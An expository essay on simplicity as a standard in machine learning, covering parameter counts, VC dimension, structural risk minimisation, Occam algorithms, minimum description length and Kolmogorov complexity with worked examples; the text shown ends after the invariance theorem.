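# Simplicity as a standard for explaining machine-learning models, and why model complexity has no universal definition

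## What can be simple: a model, its class, its explanation or its training

Occam's razor, named after the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham, is the principle that, other things being equal, a simpler theory is better than a more complicated one. Scientists in many fields appeal to it. Machine-learning researchers, who build programs by fitting them to data, do so when they choose between models and when they try to explain how a finished model works. To apply the principle, they have to decide which thing should be simple and then how to measure its simplicity. Several things about a neural network could be measured, and one can be very simple while another is enormous.

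### How a model learns from data

In supervised learning, a program receives inputs paired with correct outputs, and the aim is to find a rule that also gives good outputs for new inputs. *From Horner's rule to neural networks* (Pareschi, 2026) uses the simplest case, fitting a curve to points, to introduce most of the field's vocabulary. Suppose the true relation is y = x, but noisy measurements at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 3. A polynomial a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … has adjustable coefficients, called parameters. Training means choosing them so that the curve passes close to the points.

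Researchers measure how close the curve is to the points with a number called the loss. For problems of this kind they usually use the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between the curve and the points. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) explains that squaring stops positive and negative gaps from cancelling and gives large gaps more weight. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the program computes how fast the loss changes with each parameter and shifts all the parameters in the direction of steepest decrease. For a straight line that starts at a₀ = a₁ = 0, the mean squared error on the four points is 3.375. One step of size 0.05 changes the line to roughly 0.15 + 0.34x and cuts the error to 1.22. Many more steps lead to 0.15 + 0.9x, the straight line with the lowest error on these points.

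The purpose of a low error on the training points is to predict other points well. Holding back some points as a test set gives an estimate of how well a curve will predict new data. The test set here is two more measurements, at x = 0.5 and x = 2.5, both free of noise.

| Fitted curve | Training error | Test error | Prediction at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| Line: 0.15 + 0.9x | 0.11 | 0.01 | 3.75 |
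| Cubic: 3.25x − 2.25x² + 0.5x³ | 0 | 0.39 | 9 |

The constant underfits because it is too rigid to follow the trend, so it does badly on both sets. The cubic overfits. It passes through all four training points, noise included, so it bends away from the true line between them and rises far above it at x = 4. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) introduces overfitting with the general rule that a polynomial of degree K − 1 can pass exactly through any K points with different x-values. In a larger example, *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) plots both errors against the order of the polynomial. Training error keeps falling as the order rises, while test error falls until order 5 and then rises. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's training error and its expected error on new data from the same source.

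Plots like that one are the standard argument for simple models, but the U is sometimes only the first part of the curve. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) shows polynomials of degree 1, 3, 20 and 1,000 fitted to data generated from a cubic. The polynomials of degree 3 and 1,000 both predict well. When parameters outnumber data points, many curves can fit the data perfectly, and how well the fitted model predicts depends on which curve the training procedure returns. Implicit regularisation is a procedure's tendency to return some of these curves rather than others without being explicitly set up to do so.

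In a polynomial the building blocks x, x², x³ stay the same throughout, and training only decides how much of each to use. Pareschi presents a neural network as the next step, in which the building blocks have parameters of their own. A small network with one input, one output and h hidden units computes

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕ tanh(bₕx + cₕ),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that equals 0 at 0 and levels off at −1 and 1. Each tanh term is one hidden unit. The a's and b's are the weights, which scale what goes out of each unit and what comes in; the c's and d are the biases, which shift it. Larger networks stack such layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The loss and gradient descent work as before.

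### Five things the word can describe

Take a network of this form with a million hidden units, hence 3,000,001 parameters, and train it on the four points with every parameter starting at zero. The rate at which the loss changes with each a contains the factor tanh(0), which is zero. For each b and c the rate contains the factor a, which is also zero. Gradient descent therefore leaves all the weights where they are and moves only the output bias d, which settles at the average of the training values, 1.5. The million-unit network ends up in the same place as the constant in the table. (Practitioners avoid this by starting from random weights. *Deep Learning with Zero Initialization* describes a method that does learn from an all-zero start, so the failure belongs to plain gradient descent on a network like this one.)

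Even if this network is simple, its model class, the set of all functions that the learning method could have returned, is not. With other weights, the same million units could fit the four points exactly, or any other four values at the same positions. A class's capacity is how flexibly it can fit arbitrary data, and the best-known measure of capacity is the VC dimension.

The learned function, the mapping from inputs to outputs that training produced, is about as simple as a function can be, because it gives 1.5 for every input. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) defines the rank of a parameter setting as the smallest number of hidden units that could compute the same function. A unit with a zero outgoing weight contributes nothing, so one can delete it. A unit with a zero incoming weight contributes only a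 constant, so one can add that constant to the output bias and delete the unit. All million units in this network can be removed in these ways, so the rank is 0.

The trained network is the function together with the weights and architecture that compute it. It still contains a million units, and running it without first simplifying it takes a million useless multiplications. One function generally corresponds to a great many trained networks. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes to a network's weights that leave its function unchanged. Examples include swapping two hidden units along with their weights or, in a tanh network, flipping the sign of everything going into and coming out of a unit. For ten distinct units, these two operations give about 3.7 billion settings of the weights that all compute the same function. A complexity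 measure computed from the weights may therefore give different values for two networks that behave identically.

An explanation, by contrast, is an account of how or why the network behaves as it does. "All the weights are zero, so only the output bias reaches the output" is complete and takes one sentence. A list of the million units with the contribution of each would be equally accurate but useless to a human reader. Neither account explains why the weights are zero. The argument about gradients above does, but it is longer and concerns the training process, which includes the architecture, the loss, the learning rule, the starting weights and the data. Different processes can also produce the same network. Someone could type in the zeros and the 1.5 by hand, without training, or start from random weights and train with a loss that penalises large weights heavily enough to drive them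 all towards zero over thousands of steps.

The all-zero network is an extreme case, and Farrugia-Roberts points out that exactly compressible networks are rare among all possible settings of the weights. But a large class can also yield a simple function in models that people would want to use. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, takes a high-degree polynomial and adds to its loss a penalty that grows with the power of x, so that a large coefficient on x¹⁰ is penalized much more than the same coefficient on x. If the data lie on a straight line, training returns a straight line, because the higher terms would add to the penalty without improving the fit. This model is complex only in the sense that its class contains wildly oscillating curves, since the learned function has just two coefficients that matter.

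### Occam's razor and its two readings

Ockham wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". In *Ockham's Razor*, Sober (2026) traces the idea back to Aristotle's principle that nature does nothing in vain, and treats the razor as a family of principles with different uses. Dubova and colleagues sort many notions of simplicity in scientific modelling into two broad kinds, which they say people have used interchangeably when defending simple models.

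Parsimony by constraints is a preference for the less flexible model, the one that could fit fewer distinct patterns in the data. For example, a model on which an untested drug has no effect allows only one kind of result, so it is more parsimonious than a model on which the drug may have any effect, good or bad and of any size. Parsimony by components is a preference for the model with fewer meaningful parts, such as causes, mechanisms or variables. In this sense, Chomsky's theory that a small set of universal rules underlies all human languages is more parsimonious than a theory with separate rules for different languages.

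Parsimony in components and parsimony in constraints often go together. Adding a variable to a regression gives the model another component, and because the variable's coefficient is fitted to the data, the model can also fit more patterns. Uncertainty about the components has a similar effect. Climate models incorporate many structural hypotheses on which scientists disagree, so a given model is compatible with many outcomes. But when the components are neither adjustable nor uncertain, a model can have many of them and still allow few outcomes. Dubova and colleagues give the example of quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of how light and matter interact. It posits many theoretical components, yet its predictions are so precise that it is about as parsimonious in its constraints as a theory gets.

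A trained network is in this respect more like quantum electrodynamics than like a regression that has not yet been fitted. Before training, a network with a million hidden units is a very flexible class of models. Training fixes the weights, and a network of the kind described above then gives one definite output for each input, so it is no longer flexible even though it still has all its parts. Parsimony by constraints is therefore best suited to model classes. It barely distinguishes between trained networks of this kind, whatever their size, whereas one can count the components of a network or an explanation at any time. Whether to assess a class or a fitted instance, and whether to do so before or after fitting, are among the unsettled choices that Dubova and colleagues list for using the razor.

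Counting a model's components requires first deciding what counts as a component. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes the number of kinds of thing a theory posits from the number of individual things. A million identical hidden units are one component if we count kinds, but a million if we count individuals. The entry also distinguishes parsimony, which concerns the things posited, from elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, and describes a typical trade-off between the two. Positing Neptune before anyone had observed it added a planet to the solar system, but it let astronomers explain the irregular orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of celestial mechanics. Explaining a neural network can involve the same trade-off if assuming one more internal part shortens the rules for all the others.

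### Two questions about simplicity

People often treat simplicity as a point in favour of an explanation. Dubova and colleagues cite experiments in which laypeople often preferred explanations with fewer causes, and also explanations that could fit fewer possible results. They add that other researchers have linked the preference to the limits of human cognition, which would make it a fact about the audience. The mathematician Henri Poincaré similarly observed, in a remark quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity*, that everyone calls simple "what he finds easy to understand, according to his habits". Sober accepts that people find simple theories easy to grasp and beautiful, but replies that this does not show why simplicity should bear on whether a theory is true.

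The answer may also depend on what "count in favour" means. One can hold that a simpler theory is more reasonable to believe, or only that it is more reasonable to adopt as a working theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these claims need different justifications. Sober also distinguishes a razor of silence from a razor of denial. If cause A is enough to account for some behaviour, the razor of silence recommends leaving a second cause B out of the account and taking no view on whether it is present, while the razor of denial recommends concluding that B is absent. Likewise, a short account of a network that omits most of the hidden units may be a good summary of the ones that matter most for some purpose, but inferring that the omitted units do nothing is a much bolder step.

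The other question is whether all these judgements are about a single property called complexity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* surveys several rival measures from philosophers, among them syntactic measures, Nelson Goodman's, Paul Thagard's and one that identifies simplicity with testability. Statistics and computer science supply more: the number of parameters, the VC dimension, the length of a description in some code, and Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. If these measures agreed, or if one of them had a claim to be the right one, a researcher could settle which of two explanations is simpler and then ask whether that matters. Otherwise, "simpler explanations are better" is not a definite claim until the person making it says which measure they mean and what they are applying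 it to.

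## Parameter counts and the capacity of a model class

The number of parameters is the easiest measure of a model's complexity to compute, and it works well for polynomials, since each extra coefficient makes the curve more flexible. But the count depends on how the model is written. The formulas y = a + bx and y = a + (b + c + d)x describe the same straight lines, although the first has two parameters and the second has four. Rewriting can also reduce the count. Alternating the decimal digits of 0.27 and 0.91 gives 0.2971, from which both numbers can be recovered, so a single parameter can replace two of this kind. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, conclude that a set of parameters is just one way of describing a family of functions, no more correct than any other.

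### One parameter, unlimited flexibility

The standard counterexample to parameter counting is a family of sine waves. Suppose that the inputs are numbers and that a classifier labels x positive if sin(αx) is above zero and negative if it is below. The whole class, sign(sin αx), has a single parameter α, which sets how fast the wave oscillates. Now take the points x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.01, and write yᵢ = 1 if we want point i to be positive and yᵢ = 0 if we want it to be negative. The formula

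α = π(1 + Σ(1 − yᵢ)10ⁱ)

gives a suitable α for each of the four possible labellings.

| Wanted labels for 0.1 and 0.01 | α | sin(0.1α) | sin(0.01α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive, positive | π | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| negative, positive | 11π | −0.31 | 0.34 |
| positive, negative | 101π | 0.31 | −0.03 |
| negative, negative | 111π | −0.31 | −0.34 |

The same formula works for any number of points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. When we multiply α by the j-th point, the term for that point adds π if its label is negative, which flips the sign of the sine, and adds nothing if its label is positive. The terms for later points add multiples of 10π, which leave the sine unchanged. The remaining terms add up to a positive angle smaller than π/9, which is too small to change the sign.

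The decimal digits of α/π are a 1 for every negative label, a 0 for every positive label, and a final 1. The parameter is therefore a list of the wanted labels written as a single number. Since a real number can have any number of digits, one parameter can hold a million labels as easily as two.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

A better measure would depend on what a model class can fit, not on how its functions are written. A class shatters a set of m points if, for each of the 2ᵐ ways of labelling them positive or negative, some function in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If the class shatters sets of every size, as the sine class does, its VC dimension is infinite.

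A model class has VC dimension at least n if it shatters at least one set of n points. The sine class cannot label the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 positive, positive, negative, positive. The first three labels force α to lie between π/3 and π/2, up to multiples of 2π, and sin(4α) is negative there. The class does shatter other sets of four points, and its VC dimension is infinite because it shatters some set of every finite size.

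Straight lines that divide a plane into a positive and a negative side have VC dimension 3. They can label the corners of a triangle in all eight possible ways, but they cannot label any set of four points in all sixteen. If the four points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. Replacing the lines with quadratic curves raises the VC dimension to 6, and cubic curves raise it to 10. For polynomials, capacity rises with the number of coefficients, which helps explain why parameter counting looked reasonable.

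Researchers disagree about whether low capacity should be called simplicity. Vapnik took Occam's razor to recommend the smallest number of parameters, found no theorem to support that, and suggested that statisticians should perhaps discard the razor. The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni preferred to say that learning methods trade fit against "something else". Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, replies that the sine class looks simple only to someone reading its formula, and is as complex as a class can be when judged by the data it can fit. Dubova and colleagues call this second sense of simplicity parsimony by constraints, and Sterkenburg claims only that VC dimension is one plausible measure of it. Unlike a parameter count, the VC dimension of a class stays the same when its functions are rewritten. Rewriting the data can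 change it, however. Treating each pair of observations as a single observation lowers the VC dimension, but it also reduces the number of observations.

### From capacity to a guarantee

Capacity matters because it is connected to the generalisation gap. Statistical learning theory, the framework in which Vapnik and Chervonenkis worked, assumes that training examples and new examples are drawn independently from one fixed but unknown distribution. A classifier's training error is the share of training examples it mislabels, and its true error is the probability that it mislabels a new example.

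If a function is fixed before anyone sees the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far its training error is likely to be from its expected error on new data. The probability that the two differ by more than ε after m examples is at most 2e^(−2mε²), so 738 examples are enough for 95% confidence that they differ by no more than 0.05. Training, however, chooses a function after looking at the data, and it favours functions with a low training error, which some may have only by chance. A guarantee for the chosen function therefore has to cover every function that training might have chosen. If the class contains N functions, the probability that at least one of them has a gap above ε is at most 2Ne^(−2mε²). For the same confidence and gap, this bound requires 2,120 examples for a class of a thousand functions and 3,501 for a class of a million.

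Uniform convergence is the general form of this property. A class has it if, for every margin ε and failure probability δ, some sample size is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training errors of all functions in the class are within ε of their true errors. The same sample size must work for every distribution.

Most classes of interest contain infinitely many functions, so one cannot multiply by N. But on m points the functions can differ only in the labels they give, and a class of finite VC dimension produces relatively few labellings. On 100 points, a class of VC dimension 3 produces at most 166,751 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible labellings. The sine class can produce all of them on suitably chosen points, so the guarantee fails for it. Suppose the inputs are 2m of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, all equally likely. A sample of m examples leaves at least half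 the points unseen. For some α, the sine function labels every sampled point correctly and every other point incorrectly, so its training error is 0 and its true error is at least one half.

The fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory states that a class has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The quantitative version gives the number of examples required, up to constant factors, as (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension. Halving the margin ε quadruples this number, and when d is large, doubling d roughly doubles it.

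The theorem also justifies a simple learning rule, empirical risk minimisation, which returns a function with the lowest training error in the class. Suppose every function's training error is within ε of its true error. The returned function's true error is then at most ε above its training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the best function in the class. The best function's training error is at most ε above its true error. So the returned function does at most 2ε worse on new data than the best function in the class.

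### An argument from means to ends

Sterkenburg uses this theorem to justify Occam's razor, treating simplicity as a means to reliable prediction. The guarantee requires a class of finite VC dimension, and a stronger guarantee from the same amount of data requires a lower VC dimension. Anyone who ought to want such guarantees therefore has a reason to choose a class as simple as the problem allows.

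This argument does not assume that the world is simple. The theorem holds for every distribution, however complicated the true relation between inputs and labels. This is possible because it guarantees only a function nearly as good as the best one in the class, and the best one may be bad. For example, a class whose only function labels every input negative has VC dimension 0, and that function's training error is an excellent estimate of its true error. But if half of all inputs are positive, both errors will be about 50%.

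The true error of the returned function is the error of the best function in the class plus the extra error from failing to find that function. Lowering the capacity of the class controls only the extra error. If nothing else mattered, the useless one-function class would always be the best choice, and Sterkenburg accepts that knowledge of the problem has to counter this preference for small classes. Someone who expects a curved boundary between positive and negative cases has good reason to reject straight lines, however strong their guarantee. A second advantage of small classes is that researchers can usually tell when they have chosen a bad one. When the gap between training error and true error is small, a class with no good function in it produces a high training error, and the researcher can try another class. In the sine class, the training error can be zero whether or not the chosen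 function is any good.

Even when their assumptions hold, the guarantees describe how often a method succeeds over repeated samples, not the probability that the particular function it chose is good. They must also cover the worst possible distribution, so they are often far too pessimistic. In experiments in the early 1990s, David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro found that learners could manage with much smaller samples than the guarantees required.

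### What the no-free-lunch theorems leave standing

People often cite the no-free-lunch theorems against any general argument for simplicity. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) give a version in which no learning algorithm does better than random guessing on average over all possible target functions, weighted equally. For example, three yes-or-no inputs give eight possible cases. Suppose that training reveals the labels of six of them. The other two labels can take four combinations, all compatible with the data. Any prediction gets both labels right in one combination, one right in two, and neither right in the last, for an average of one out of two. A learner that prefers simple functions therefore scores the same on average as one that prefers complicated functions.

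In a more recent version, which doesn't use averaging, every learning algorithm does badly on some distribution where another algorithm does well. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos used results of this kind in 1999 to argue that simpler models cannot be more accurate in general, since for every domain where they are more accurate, there is another where they are less accurate.

Sterkenburg agrees with Domingos about this but denies that it affects the means-ends argument. Empirical risk minimisation takes two inputs, the data and a model class. Fixing the class gives an ordinary learning algorithm, which by the no-free-lunch theorems will fail wherever the class contains no good function. But empirical risk minimisation still has a general guarantee that, for any class of finite VC dimension, it will probably get close to the best function in that class. The theorems therefore rule out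 a class that suits every problem, but leave open how best to proceed from a class that someone already has reason to believe in. The bound on the generalisation gap also still holds, so on a distribution that does not suit the class, the true error is high but, with enough data, so is the training error.

### Trading fit for simplicity

The advice to choose a simple class is hard to follow when researchers don't know enough about a problem to pick one confidently. Sterkenburg (2026), in a sequel also titled *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, observes that early machine-learning researchers did follow it. When LeCun and colleagues introduced convolutional networks for reading handwritten digits in 1989, they cut the number of free parameters as far as they could and cited a lower VC dimension as one benefit. Deep-learning researchers now usually start from very large, generic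 classes. Sterkenburg's second argument is meant for cases where the class is too complex for the first to apply.

It rests on structural risk minimisation, another rule from Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Before seeing the data, the researcher divides a large class into a sequence of subclasses, each of finite VC dimension, and gives each subclass a weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The rule then selects the function with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty. For a subclass with VC dimension d and weight w, the penalty is, up to a constant factor,

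√((d + ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / m).

For example, suppose the three kinds of curve in the plane from above have equal weights, δ is 0.05, the constant factor is 1, and the best curve of each kind has the training error shown.

| Subclass | VC dimension | Training error | Error plus penalty, 1,000 examples | Error plus penalty, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 3 | 0.15 | 0.234 | 0.158 |
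| Quadratic curves | 6 | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.110 |
| Cubic curves | 10 | 0.09 | 0.209 | 0.102 |

Empirical risk minimisation would return the cubic curve in both cases. With 1,000 examples, structural risk minimisation returns the quadratic, accepting one percentage point more training error in exchange for a simpler subclass. With 100,000 examples the penalties are a tenth as large, so it returns the cubic. Adding such a penalty is a form of regularisation, as is Wilson's penalty on high powers of x in a polynomial. The preference for simplicity fades as data accumulate, which would be odd if it expressed a belief that the truth is simple. The statistician Peter Grünwald calls the advice to choose simple models at small sample sizes a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false.

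A critic can still suspect that the argument is circular, because the researcher decides which subclasses come first. In 2022, Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues compared structural risk minimisation with empirical risk minimisation on a large class made up of a simple part and a complex part. Their bounds favoured structural risk minimisation when the data came from the simple part and empirical risk minimisation when they came from the complex part. The philosopher John Norton holds more generally that appeals to simplicity in induction merely stand in for specific background facts. On either view, preferring simplicity seems to help only if one has already assumed that the truth is simple.

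Sterkenburg answers that even for a researcher with no opinion about whether the truth is simple, structural risk minimisation can tighten the guarantee a lot and loosen it only slightly. In an example with 100 nested subclasses of VC dimensions 1 to 100, equal weights and δ again at 0.05, the margin in the guarantee is about 44% smaller than the one for empirical risk minimisation on the whole class if the best function lies in the 25th subclass. If the best function lies only in the 100th, the margin is about 2% larger. Structural risk minimisation has the tighter bound for 95 of the 100 subclasses.

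That helps little if the bound for the whole class was already too weak to be useful. Here Sterkenburg relies on training error being most informative for the early subclasses. If the rule selects a function from one of them, the function's training error is a good sign of whether it will predict well. If the rule has to go far down the sequence, that by itself suggests that the researcher chose the wrong ordering and should start again.

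Sterkenburg acknowledges a gap in the argument. The argument assumes that guarantees of this kind require trading fit for simplicity, but he proves only that empirical risk minimisation cannot provide them when the whole class has infinite VC dimension. The proof takes twice as many shattered points as there are training examples and labels each as some reference function does, but with a one-in-three chance of error. Empirical risk minimisation reproduces the errors in its training sample, so it does measurably worse than the reference function with a probability that does not shrink as the sample grows. The proof does not rule out every other method, and Sterkenburg mentions cross-validation, which compares models on held-out data, as a possible exception. Neither argument explains why large networks that fit noisy data perfectly, with no penalty for complexity, still predict well, since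 these networks neither belong to a simple class nor trade fit for simplicity.

### Small classes of complicated functions

Both arguments concern the capacity of classes, and a class can have low capacity even if none of its functions is simple. The calculation above used the number of functions, N, but not their form. A thousand complicated rules therefore need the same 2,120 examples as a thousand simple ones, provided that someone lists the rules before seeing the data.

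The statistician Cosma Shalizi's *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) makes the point with prime numbers. Suppose we list all possible classification rules and keep only those in position m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of training examples. With 100 examples, there are 25 such primes. A rule with a true error of 10% or more fits all 100 examples with probability at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, so the probability that any of the 25 has an error that high and still fits every example is below 0.07%. If one of the 25 fits the data perfectly, it has as good a guarantee as any short rule from an equally small class, even though most of the 25 are gigantic programs. For m = 5, the position in the list is a number with 2,185 digits, and for m = 97 the number of digits is itself about 10¹⁹³. The proof uses only the number of rules, so it would work for any 25, including rules with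 no description as short as "position 97^(97^97)".

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, had already noticed this in 1978, in one of the first papers to use capacity to connect a model's complexity with its credibility. Pearl considered the functions that a language can express in sentences up to a certain length. Because there are few short sentences, these functions form a small class, which gives good guarantees. But Pearl added that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis", since any other set of the same number of functions would have given identical results.

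Despite the warning, others read similar theorems as support for the razor. In 1987 Blumer and colleagues published a result about what they called Occam algorithms. Suppose that an unknown target rule, which takes ℓ bits to write down, labels the examples without error. An Occam algorithm must run in a reasonable time and find a rule that fits all m examples and takes at most ℓᶜmᵃ bits, where c is at least 1 and a is at least 0 but below 1. Because a is below 1, the permitted length grows more slowly than the data, and eventually there are too few permitted rules for a bad one to be likely to fit all the examples by luck. With ℓ = 10, c = 1 and a = ½, 10,000 examples allow rules of up to 1,000 bits. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of these, and each one with 10% error is so unlikely to fit all the examples that the probability of any of them doing so is below 1 in 10¹⁵⁶. With only 1,000 examples,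 the same calculation gives no guarantee.

Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, proves a very similar theorem for an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which needs the same number of examples but restricts itself to an equally large set of the most complex rules. If the original theorem justified a preference for simple rules, the new one would justify a preference for complex rules, so Herrmann concludes that neither does. Herrmann argues that learning is possible when the set of candidate rules does not grow too fast and includes something sufficiently similar to the target. The similarity assumption usually goes unstated, but Herrmann thinks it contributes most to making learning possible.

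Keinath-Esmail and Louis dispute both the construction and the diagnosis. If every rule can have infinitely many representations of ever greater length, no rules are the most complex. One could count only the shortest representation of each rule, but for some classes finding it is computationally intractable. They also argue that an Occam algorithm does not need the similarity assumption. Its length limit is never below ℓ, so the target is always among the candidates. An algorithm that starts from the complex end has no such guarantee. If the target is known only to exceed some length, the algorithm would have to keep nearly all of the 2^(2ⁿ) rules on n yes-or-no inputs to be certain of including it. The number of examples it needs would then grow roughly in proportion to 2ⁿ, which passes a billion at 30 inputs.

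This reply gives simplicity a real but limited use. Lengths start at zero, so a learner that knows nothing about the target can raise the limit on rule length step by step until the target falls within it. The number of rules to consider stays manageable if the target is short, and becomes enormous if it is long. Keinath-Esmail and Louis call this a pragmatic use of simplicity, and say that any other discrete quantity with an obvious lower bound could in principle serve instead. They agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms give no reason to think simple rules are more likely to be correct. They do not think this conclusion is changed by a stronger theorem, proved by Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt in 1990, that for many classes an Occam algorithm exists if any efficient learning algorithm does. The theorem does not make the Occam algorithm better than the other algorithms.

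Sterkenburg can accept all of this, because his arguments never relied on the simplicity of individual functions. Functions with short descriptions always form a small class, but the functions in a small class need not have short descriptions. This one-way connection may help explain why preferring simple functions so often seems to work, but it does not justify the preference, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that justifies it for individual functions.

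Whether a description is short also depends on the language it is written in. Herrmann raises this as an objection to Occam algorithms. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that this is to be expected, because how easily a class can be learned also depends on the representation. Shalizi sympathises with much of their reply but doubts that they are fair to call the Anti-Occam algorithms ill-defined. He thinks these algorithms are well defined but depend on the chosen representation, as the original Occam algorithms do.

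## Description length and its dependence on a language

Description length can rank two functions from the same class, which the VC dimension cannot do because it belongs to the class as a whole. One can write each function down separately and count the bits. The idea behind description length is that any regularity in an object allows a shorter description. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third looks random but has about four times as many 0s as 1s, so it can be compressed to roughly 7,200 bits.

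The same approach works for functions if we list their outputs in a fixed order. A function of three yes-or-no inputs, for example, becomes a string of eight bits.

### The shortest program

Fix a general-purpose programming language or, in the theory, a universal Turing machine U, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and stop:

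K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

The first million digits of π have low complexity because a short program computes them. Most strings have high complexity because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so such programs can produce fewer than one in 1,024 of the n-bit strings.

### A rule with exceptions

Real data are rarely perfectly regular, and a good description often consists of a rule plus a list of corrections. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, turns this into a criterion for choosing hypotheses. In its simplest version, one picks the hypothesis H with the lowest value of

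L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data D with its help.

For example, suppose we have 1,024 cases, numbered 0 to 1,023, each labeled positive or negative. The cases below 600 are negative and the rest are positive, apart from 20 isolated exceptions, 12 of them below 600. A plain list of the labels takes 1,024 bits. We can state a rule by starting from "negative" and giving the positions where the label switches. Each position takes 10 bits, and the number of switches takes 11. We can state the exceptions the same way, with 11 bits for their number and 10 for each position.

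| Description | Bits for the rule | Bits for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Always negative, 428 exceptions | 11 | 4,291 | 4,302 |
| One switch at 600, 20 exceptions | 21 | 211 | 232 |
| 41 switches, no exceptions | 421 | 11 | 432 |

The rule with one switch gives the shorter description, even after its exceptions are listed. The rule with 41 switches fits every label, but it needs two switches for each isolated exception, one to leave the pattern and one to return to it, so it takes 200 bits more than listing the exceptions separately. It overfits, and we can reject it by this criterion without test data.

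The totals depend on the code, however. Giving the position of each of the 20 exceptions takes 200 bits. We could instead number all the possible sets of 20 cases and give the number of the right set, which takes 139. The same description is shortest with either code here. But if the one-switch rule had 200 exceptions, it would take 2,032 bits with the first code, about twice as many as the plain list, and about 757 with the second. Stating the rule would then save bits only with the second code.

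Grünwald considers this problem solved for L(D|H) but not for L(H). If a hypothesis gives the data a probability P(D|H), the only reasonable code length is −log₂ P(D|H). No such standard exists for the hypothesis itself, which can be long in one code and short in another. Rissanen's later, refined version therefore encodes the data with a single code for the whole model class instead of encoding individual hypotheses. It adds a term that increases with the richness of the class, meaning roughly the number of distinguishable hypotheses it contains.

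This complexity penalty can distinguish between classes with the same number of parameters. Two classic formulas for how strong a stimulus feels, Stevens's y = axᵇ and Fechner's y = a ln(x + b), have two parameters each. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's formula with added noise, and Stevens's formula fitted 67% of them better than Fechner's did. The refined method gives Stevens's formula a much higher complexity. But it removes the arbitrary choice of code by going back to measuring whole classes, so it no longer ranks two functions within a class. Comparing infinitely many classes also requires bringing back part of the two-part code.

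### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff, who arrived at a version of Kolmogorov complexity before Kolmogorov did, wanted to use program lengths for prediction. Imagine feeding U an endless stream of coin tosses as its program. The probability that the stream begins with a particular program p is 2 to the minus its length, so a 10-bit program is 1,024 times as likely as a 20-bit one. Solomonoff's prior gives a string x the total probability of all the programs that make U print something beginning with x:

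Q_U(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|).

The sum includes only minimal programs, which no longer produce x if bits are cut off the end. The probability of a given next bit is the prior of x extended by that bit, divided by the prior of x. Suppose only three programs fit the bits seen so far, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits, and the first continues with 0 while the other two continue with 1. Their weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1, so the probability of a 0 is 8/11, or 73%.

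In 1978 Solomonoff proved that this method's predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process, which may involve chance, generates the data. The total expected error over an infinite sequence is at most −log₂ of the weight that U gives to the process, so a process with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ leads to at most 100 bits of error. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue from such results that Solomonoff's method deals with many problems in other accounts of induction.

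### What the invariance theorem guarantees

K_U and Q_U both depend on the choice of U. The standard response is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered independently in the 1960s. For any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c_UV such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c_UV.

The proof uses a translator, a program t in U that reads any V-program and runs it. If p is the shortest V-program for x, then t followed by p is a U-program for x, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of t. A translator in the other direction bounds K_V(x) in the same way, and c_UV is the length of the longer translator.

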